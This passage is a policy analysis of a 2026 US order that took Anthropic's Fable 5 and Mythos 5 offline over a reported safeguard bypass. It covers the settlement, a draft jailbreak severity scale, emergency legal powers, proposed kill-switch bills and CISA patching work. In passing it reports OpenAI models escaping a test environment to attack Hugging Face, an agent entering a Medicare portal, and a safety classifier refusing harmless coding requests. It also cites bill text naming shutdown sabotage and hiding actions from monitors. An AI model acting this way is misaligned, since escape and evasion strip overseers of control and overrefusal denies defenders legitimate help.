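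On Friday 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for organisations named in an annex to a new letter, for their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

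Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after agency heads approved the changes. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### The terms of the settlement

The technical part was a new classifier trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. That figure covers only one technique, so it gives little idea of how well Fable 5 would resist others. Anthropic thinks no model can be made completely immune to bypasses.

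The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This weakens security because defenders make many of those requests. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), five senators said Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model during the July intrusion because American models refused to help.

CAISI's view is public only through Anthropic's summary, which says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown over the old safeguards. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed, which would fit its reported rejection of the first fixes.

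Anthropic also made four broader commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it.
- It will provide teams and computing power for joint security research.
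- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

Lutnick's summary was shorter but in one respect broader. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. He did not say whether this would let officials delay a release. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), he also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Early access is voluntary for other developers under the executive order, but Anthropic now risks another shutdown if it stops cooperating.

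The most useful part for future cases may be a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
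- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell would have been serious before the flaw was known, but it would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

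Amazon's bypass would also rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, and near the top of the scale on the officials' account. With the scale, both sides would at least have known to test whether Fable 5 was giving users anything they could not get elsewhere. But a developer scoring its own model has an incentive to find a weaker model that can do the same thing, so someone else should check the score.

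### Whether the procedure worked

The government imposed the order quickly but took 18 days to lift it. The letter came about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, and the models were offline less than five hours later. That speed would have been valuable if the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, because attackers could have started using it at once.

The government took strong action on much weaker evidence. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had received only a verbal description of the problem. S&P Global reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and that he named CAISI as the body that assesses models. A US official also said the government had run its own tests. Neither gave results or said how much testing the government had done before it sent the letter. An emergency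 order can reasonably rest on incomplete evidence, but the government should then show the developer that evidence within a day or two.

The order was also too broad for the problem officials described. The reported bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a less restricted model. The earlier dispute over who was getting Mythos explains that part of the order better than Amazon's report does. For Fable 5, officials could have sought a short pause or tighter blocking of cyber requests while they checked the finding. They say they did ask for a pause and that Anthropic's attitude left them no choice. Even so, the letter applied "until further notice", which put the government under no pressure to finish its review.

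The order heavily affected users abroad, although they could still use Anthropic's older models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, an essay by Justin Hendrix, notes that many allies were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. It also points out the contradiction in Washington making Anthropic cut off US allies a week after a presidential memorandum had called for contracts to ensure that no company could switch off AI that US national security staff depend on.

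French and British politicians responded by calling for AI that no foreign government could turn off. The five senators warned that customers might move to Chinese models and noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. The shutdown may not have caused that rise, but it gave customers a reason to prefer models they can download.

The two sides used different comparisons to judge whether the order treated companies equally. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were less of a threat because they fell short of Mythos's level. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced and found that its competitors' models produced it too. The official's approach makes sense in principle, since a gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But there was no published threshold, and GPT-5.5 had matched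 the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* that acting against one model won't help when the whole field is becoming more capable.

Some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. The evidence for retaliation is fairly weak. Amazon raised the alarm, Bessent had recently helped to repair relations with the company, and the government lifted the order once it was satisfied with the changes.

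There is better evidence that personal distrust shaped the response. One official told Axios, "They screwed us", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix". Without written criteria, Anthropic could not show that it had met the standard, nor could the government show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

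Hendrix blames the lack of an established procedure. In January 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era scheme under which Commerce collected developers' safety test results, and it had not replaced it with a binding process by the time Jassy called. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders.

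In their letter of 3 August, the senators asked the administration to explain what notice a developer would get, how it could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and where it could appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. These safeguards need not slow the government's response in the first few hours. A law could let the government order an immediate pause that expires after a week or two unless officials produce written evidence, and require them to check comparable models before extending it. Under such a rule, Fable 5 would still have gone offline on the night of 12 June, but the government would have had until the end of the month at most to justify keeping it offline.

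## Emergency, defence and procurement powers

Export control law affected Fable 5's American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Officials who want to restrict or take over a model inside the United States have to rely on other laws, which mostly deal with wartime production, sanctions, telecommunications and government purchasing.

| Power | Trigger | Who signs | Speed | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
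|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I (priority orders) | A "national defense" need | The president or one of six agencies | Days | US companies | Designed to obtain goods, not to stop sales |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII (information) | A need for information about an industry | Usually Commerce | Weeks | US companies | Produces only information |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat with a substantial foreign source | The president | Same day | People under US jurisdiction, in dealings that involve a foreign interest | Exempts information; a poor fit for domestic sales |
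| 2019 order on foreign technology | Undue risk from technology linked to a foreign adversary | The Commerce secretary | Usually months | Foreign suppliers and their US customers | Does not cover American models |
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or the threat of it; for radio, other emergencies too | The president | Same day | Radio stations and wire networks | Written for radio and telephones |
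| Supply-chain-risk designation | A risk that an adversary could sabotage a government system | The head of the Pentagon or another agency | Days, if urgent | Federal buyers and their contractors | Leaves sales to the public alone |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could direct industry during the Korean War. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that most of the powers expired on 30 September 2025. Congress later revived them, and as of February 2026 they were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

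A stopgap funding law then extended the Act again, but only for as long as the stopgap lasts, which is until 11 December 2026 at the latest, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* summary. The Act is therefore in force in early December, with about a week left unless Congress extends it. The administration still relies on the Act and turned to it in October to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports.

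Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026) describes the most familiar one as queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government places an order, and the company must fill it before anyone else's. The developer of a hosted model would have to serve government requests first, which could help if defenders urgently needed a restricted model and the developer was short of computing power.

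Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. This allocation power comes closest to a power to restrict a model. In theory, an order could reserve all of a model's capacity for the government and approved defenders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the government could also tell developers that fail to meet its conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The memo calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and notes that no government has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

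An allocation order would also require findings that don't fit a dangerous model well. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. With a dangerous model, the problem is nearly the opposite, because too many people can get it. The government could argue that the computing power needed to run the model is scarce, but a court would probably notice that the real aim was to stop the public from using the model.

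H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the Act, would further restrict the priority powers by letting the president use them only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. For a cyber threat, the president could meet the new condition by declaring a national emergency himself, which would weaken the restriction.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in his 2023 AI order to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Critics said the Act was about production and could not support such a demand. The Institute for Law & AI memo, written while the order was in force, found that argument weak but accepted that indefinite reporting was unusual, because earlier surveys had covered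 an industry at a single point in time. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025 before any court settled the question.

Requiring developers to hand over a model goes further than requiring them to report on it. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that Title VII of the Defense Production Act mainly helps officials administer the rest of the Act, and that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any part of it. A president could therefore probably revive Biden's reporting scheme, but would have more trouble turning the NSA's voluntary testing into a legal duty.

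### Emergency powers over trade and networks

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the ban can take effect the same day.

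This could work against a foreign laboratory or an American developer's dealings with foreign customers, but it is a poor fit for a California company serving a customer in Ohio. The government might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, or argue that foreign hackers hide among its American users, but either argument would bring a large part of the domestic economy under a law meant for foreign threats.

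The Act also bars the president from directly or indirectly regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 2020, two federal courts relied on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A model's written answers look much like information, but a working exploit is a harder case. The exemption also has exceptions, including one for some export-controlled material. No court is known to have ruled on how the exemption applies to a model.

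The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs. Rozenshtein takes the case as a sign that courts distrust claims of vast authority based on ambiguous wording. The ruling would hurt the government most if it tried to turn the Act into a general licensing system for AI. It would have less effect on a ban, because the Act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions.

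The Institute for Law & AI lists the Act among the particularly promising authorities, while Ball and Frazier say that using it to force US companies into a review would stretch the law further than courts would likely accept. These assessments are compatible because the Institute was also considering how to stop models spreading abroad.

President Trump used the same Act in May 2019 to issue Executive Order 13873, on foreign technology in American networks. The order lets the Commerce secretary prohibit deals involving technology from companies that foreign adversaries such as China or Russia own, control or can direct. In June 2024, Commerce used these powers to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

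Commerce could try the same against the American business of Z.ai or Moonshot AI, and perhaps against US cloud companies that host their models. It could not use the order against Anthropic or OpenAI. Even for Chinese models, the process would be slow because the department's rules allow 180 days to decide a case. Such a ban would also meet domestic resistance. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that nearly 200 US startups urged Washington not to ban Chinese open-weight models.

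Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", or take control of it with fair payment to the owner, if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. For radio, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. No president has used the section against an internet service. A government lawyer could argue that a data centre's network connection is a wire facility, but closing it would cut off everything else in the building, and a dangerous test result is not a threat of war. Ball and Frazier dismiss this law along with IEEPA, and the Institute for Law & AI rates the radio clause as less promising than the Defense Production Act.

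### The supply-chain designation against Anthropic

Two procurement statutes let officials keep a risky supplier out of sensitive government systems. Only the Pentagon can use the first, while agencies across the government can use the second. Congress passed them mainly out of concern about equipment that a foreign adversary might have tampered with. In 2026 the Pentagon used both against Anthropic.

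The dispute was about loosening restrictions on a model. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January it decided that all its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the new terms by that Friday.

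Rozenshtein thought the legal answer would depend on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model under different contract terms, the Act's broad language on allocation arguably favoured the government. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards, that looked more like an order for a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. He also pointed out that Hegseth was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to use a law meant for essential technology.

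The Pentagon went ahead with the designation, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer.

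The designation did very little to restrict a dangerous model. It did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 to the public in June, and officials who wanted the model offline had to use export controls. Some federal agencies were even approved users of Mythos 5.

Procurement law pressures companies through lost sales, and it works best on those that depend on government customers. Anthropic went to court rather than drop its terms. But other developers saw that a disagreement with the Pentagon could bring a damaging label, and that a court might leave part of it in place for months. That probably makes them more willing to agree to informal requests, such as the one OpenAI received before it released GPT-5.6. Rozenshtein similarly argued that a credible threat to use the Defense Production Act can change a company's behaviour even if the government might lose in court.

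The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to developers other than Anthropic. Every developer of a hosted model can change how the model behaves, so a government that disliked another developer could make much the same argument.

### The domestic gap

No federal statute plainly lets the government order an American company to stop serving a dangerous model to American citizens. The Defense Production Act comes closest among the powers above, but using it this way would require an untested reading of its allocation power and a finding of scarcity. The other laws apply only when there is a foreign connection, a war or a government purchase. Americans lost access to Fable 5 in June, but only as a side effect of a rule about foreigners.

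The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is another candidate, and its powers cover purely domestic business. It can act against unfair practices that are likely to cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, and it can ask a federal court for a quick injunction. It has used this power against companies whose weak security let hackers steal customers' data, so harm caused by criminals can count. The Institute for Law & AI includes the FTC's powers among its more promising options.

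The FTC would still have to persuade a judge that releasing the model was itself unfair. The likely victims would mostly be other organisations, not the developer's own customers, and the agency would have to weigh their losses against the model's benefits. With strong evidence of a broken safeguard, it might win a narrow injunction, but this route would not clearly allow it to stop the service the same night.

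### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

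The other main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA's director | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
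| Developers covered | Those whose model cost over $100 million in computing and earned at least $500 million the year before | Those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding |
| Review | The department reconsiders within five days; then a federal appeals court | A fast hearing in which Commerce must justify the order; then a federal district court |
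| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes |

The main limitation of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is its trigger. Under the Act's text, a covered incident can be a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It can also be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. The list does not include a dangerous test score or a working safeguard bypass that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

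The bill would therefore not have let Homeland Security restrict Mythos Preview in April or, on the public facts, Fable 5 in June. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

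The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the testing exclusion stopped applying once the models got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could rely on that phrase. The Medicare breach is a stronger case for applying the bill, because the agent was doing ordinary research when it entered the portal. The bill would still apply only if OpenAI also offered the agent's underlying model to customers.

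Once an incident qualifies, the developer has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The developer can then go to the appeals court in Washington. The penalty is $20 million a day, which after 25 days would equal the yearly revenue of the smallest covered company.

### The FRONTIER Act and a temporary power

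Others want the government to be able to act before any harm occurs. The Center for American Progress suggested a temporary power to do so, and in June Amodei called for mandatory testing.

The FRONTIER Act is the closer of the two bills to these ideas. Its Section 8 would let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Commerce would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent for that. Each order would state its reasons and what the developer had to do to end it, and Commerce would have to lift the order once the developer had done so.

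Under those terms, Anthropic would have received a written basis for the Fable 5 order instead of a verbal description, and the government would have had to defend the order at a hearing. Commerce would also have had to consider what other models could do, because the bill's definition of cyber-weapon assistance covers only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic made this comparison with other models after the shutdown.

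But the threshold is very high. The model must pose a foreseeable risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that the bill's strongest powers all depend on this threshold. A model that helped criminals attack a thousand small companies separately might never meet it, even if the total damage exceeded $1 billion.

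The section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This exclusivity rule is meant to stop agencies from using another law to avoid the safeguards. It might not have prevented the June letter, however, because Commerce justified that letter by citing the risk of foreign military-intelligence use. An agency could give a similar reason again and argue that the rule did not apply.

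### Security, abuse and feasibility

Critics of the Kill Switch Act say it would make AI systems less secure. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to an encryption chip the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access mechanism the following year. Critics worry that an attacker who got control of a shutdown mechanism could take down banks, power grids and other services that depend on AI.

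This objection is fairly weak for hosted models. The bill requires the developer to control the shutdown switch and gives the government no direct access to it, and developers can already turn off their hosted services, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The objection is stronger for models that customers run on their own machines, where a remote shutdown mechanism might give attackers something new to exploit. Developers should protect such controls carefully in either case, because a law would make them more widely known.

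Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), treats the idea of a model locking out its controllers as science fiction. But planning for a loss of control is reasonable, because OpenAI's models did escape a test environment and attack another company. A switch might still not work against a model that had gained access to the systems running it. A useful rule would require developers to test the switch under those conditions, but the bill leaves most technical details to later regulations.

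Sudden shutdowns also hurt customers. TechRepublic warns that companies would need a second model ready to take over. The bill partly addresses this by requiring Homeland Security to consider both disruption to critical infrastructure and switching to a backup or an earlier version. CyberScoop says foreign governments may avoid American models if Washington can turn them off. They already worry about this after June, and a statute with a high threshold and a time limit might worry them less than the present uncertainty does.

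The risk of abuse is harder to answer. An administration could use an emergency order to punish a company it disliked, and the California ruling shows why that fear is reasonable. The Kill Switch Act relies heavily on Homeland Security's judgement, sets no expiry date for orders, and gives only the developer a specific right to challenge one. The FRONTIER Act has much better protections, but a provisional order followed by a final one could still keep a model offline for 135 days before Commerce needed a fresh finding, compared with 18 days for Fable 5.

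Feasibility depends partly on which agency does the work. The Kill Switch Act would give CISA 90 days to write rules and then require it to check compliance through audits or inspections, although the agency is already short of staff. The Act's revenue test could miss a new company with a very dangerous model and few customers. Neither bill could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

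In May, before the executive order, Ball and Frazier argued instead that the government did not need a new power, because developers had good reasons to let CAISI test their models for two or three weeks before release. Most of the large developers have since cooperated with voluntary testing, which supports this view. But a voluntary system gives the government no way to compel a developer that refuses, which is when an emergency power would matter most.

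Neither bill is close to becoming law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He was elected chair of the House Democratic caucus on 18 November, which will give him more influence when Democrats control the House in January.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Lieu says he would reject a bill that prevented states from exceeding federal standards. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised summary in which states could keep laws that are more protective, but she had not released matching bill text by the end of the month.

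## Cyber agencies and the repair of vulnerable systems

Governments can help defenders repair the software that a dangerous model could be used to attack, even when they cannot take the model away from attackers. The software's developers and operators do most of the repair work. In the United States, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but it can only advise companies and states to do so.

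### How a flaw gets repaired

When a model reports a flaw, somebody has to check that it is real. For the FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found, this means feeding a specially built video frame to the decoder and confirming that the error occurs.

The finder then privately reports the flaw to the software's maker and keeps the details secret for a set period while the maker prepares a patch. Security specialists call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders usually go straight to the maker, but a coordinator can help if the maker does not reply or the flaw affects many products. The main American coordinators are CISA and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University. A presentation in Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) explains that CISA's analysts check that a flaw is new, open a case, put the finder in touch with the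 maker and ask the maker to confirm the claim.

Next the maker writes the patch. FFmpeg's volunteers could make the decoder reject any frame with too many slices, but would then have to check that ordinary videos still play. The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about. The maker usually publishes the number, the patch and the warning together.

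Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. Everyone who runs the software is at risk until they install the patch.

An FFmpeg patch can take a long time to reach users because other companies build the library into their products, and each has to release an update. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that after the Log4j flaw of 2021, CISA and industry needed months to find and fix the affected products. Few companies had documented which open-source code their products contained.

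### Where a flood of findings causes delay

In April, makers had repaired fewer than 1% of Mythos Preview's findings, and by September the Glasswing partners' total had passed 10,000. Checking which findings were real slowed the work at first. Organisations using Mythos and similar models have since become much better at it, and Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated".

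The delay has probably moved to writing and installing patches. A model can report a hundred flaws to an open-source project in an afternoon, but the same few volunteers have to fix them. In March the security company Mandiant said patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. Organisations also seem to be getting worse at installing patches. According to Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches shows that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of flaws in 2025 than the 38% they fixed the year before.

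Keeping a flaw secret for longer gives the maker more time to fix it, but others may find it independently. Under Anthropic's 135-day limit, the details of a flaw reported on 7 April could stay private until 20 August. AISI's low estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four months, so somebody with a new open-weight model could find the same flaw before the public hears of it.

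Defenders cannot fix every flaw at this rate, so they have to choose which to fix first. Acting CISA director Nick Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. This makes sense because many flaws are hard to reach or do little damage, which also means that the total number of unrepaired flaws somewhat exaggerates the danger. A better measure is how quickly people fix the worst few per cent.

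### What CISA can order

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which set standing rules for federal agencies, and emergency directives, which deal with urgent threats. It can issue an emergency directive when a vulnerability poses a substantial threat to federal systems, even before a break-in. When the SolarWinds espionage campaign became public in December 2020, CISA told agencies the same day to disconnect the affected software and report back by noon the next day.

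Both powers cover only civilian agencies in the executive branch, and they exclude national security systems, the military's own systems and the intelligence agencies. They do not bind hospitals, power companies or state governments. CISA can use a subpoena to make an internet provider identify the owner of a vulnerable critical-infrastructure system, but it can then only warn the owner.

In Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the White House instructed agencies how to use these powers. CISA had 30 days to issue binding directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian agencies. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems also had 30 days to strengthen the networks outside CISA's authority.

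CISA issued its main directive eight days later, on 10 June. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaces a system that treated many flaws as equally urgent. Agencies now ask four questions about each one:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
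- Does the exploit give the attacker total or only partial control?

A binding CISA directive requires federal agencies to patch the worst flaws within three days, while others can wait for the next system upgrade. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days and that more than 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines.

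Accounts of the three-day rule differ. CISA official Chris Butera told reporters that it applies to a flaw that meets three or more of the criteria. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes a flaw that meets all four, and adds that the agency must then check whether anyone has already broken in. Both could be right if the extra check applies only to flaws that meet all four.

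The difference matters for flaws that AI models find. Such a flaw may be easy to exploit automatically, give total control and affect a public website, but it will not be in the catalogue until attackers have used it. On Butera's account, agencies would have three days to fix it. If a flaw had to meet all four criteria, agencies could take longer to fix this one unless attackers used it.

Wiley Rein also notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch yet. The law firm considers the three-day deadline close to unrealistic, while Butera says agencies can meet it. Three days is slow if an attacker can write an exploit in minutes, but much faster than the weeks agencies might otherwise take.

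The directive has some influence outside government. Agencies must review their contracts so that suppliers can help them comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its own updated vulnerability rules mandatory by 7 December, and the same cloud companies also serve private customers. For everyone else the directive is advice, which CISA has encouraged states and infrastructure operators to follow.

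### CISA's staff and budget

Nearly 1,000 employees have left CISA since President Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Andersen said earlier this year that he planned to hire 300 people. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance. If all of them start, CISA will have replaced about a quarter of the people it lost, though the new employees will not have the same experience or contacts.

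The White House also asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for the 2026 financial year by about $495 million, from roughly $3 billion.

These losses probably affect CISA's advice more than its orders. A small team can write a directive in a few days, but persuading a rural water company to install a patch takes someone who knows the company and can help with the work. In June Senator Mark Warner asked CISA whether the cuts had weakened its support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In September 2025 CISA had already stopped funding the main centre that states and local governments use to share threat information.

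CISA shows some signs of rebuilding. Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that Andersen is giving priority to operational teams and regional staff, and that the agency is setting up a new structure for working with industry. CISA had missed its May deadline for the incident-reporting rule and was still finalising it at that time.

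The administration has kept CISA out of public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The executive order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for AI-discovered software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would stop organisations from scanning the same software twice, check reported flaws, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute patches.

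The order does not explain why the Treasury leads. Cybersecurity Dive points out that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Treasury Secretary Bessent was already leading the response to the model, so the choice may have depended as much on who was already involved as on who had the expertise.

On 14 July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it had begun taking in and prioritising flaws. It relies on the government's existing powers and resources. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Officials told reporters that government and industry engineers would decide together what to fix first and would use Mythos and other closed models to look for more flaws.

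In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software for initial sorting, which takes in vulnerability reports at scale, removes duplicates and helps check the rest. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open cases in VINCE, the online platform that CISA and CERT/CC use to communicate with the people who find vulnerabilities and the makers of the affected products (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

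Gold Eagle overlaps heavily with CISA's existing work. CISA's analysts were already using VINCE in April, although some accounts of the July launch described it as new. The Treasury manages the programme, which feeds reports into CISA's disclosure process on a platform that Carnegie Mellon runs. CISA says the tool adds to existing disclosure programmes and does not replace them.

Critics think this arrangement wastes effort. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given the job to CISA and that the government should restore CISA's staff. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA, but have neither with the Treasury. The Treasury has close ties to banks, but most of the flawed software comes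 from elsewhere.

CERT/CC may also become the new bottleneck. Moussouris said it lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Gold Eagle will receive reports of only a small share of flaws, because most finders will still tell the maker first. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each started coordination projects. Chainguard's Lorenc therefore has a commercial interest in doubting that people will report to the government first, but his prediction fits how disclosure already works.

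A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for attackers. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reported on 1 December that bank regulators had faced questions in Congress after a breach of a Treasury system. No public evidence links the breach to Gold Eagle, but it may make companies more reluctant to disclose their most serious flaws.

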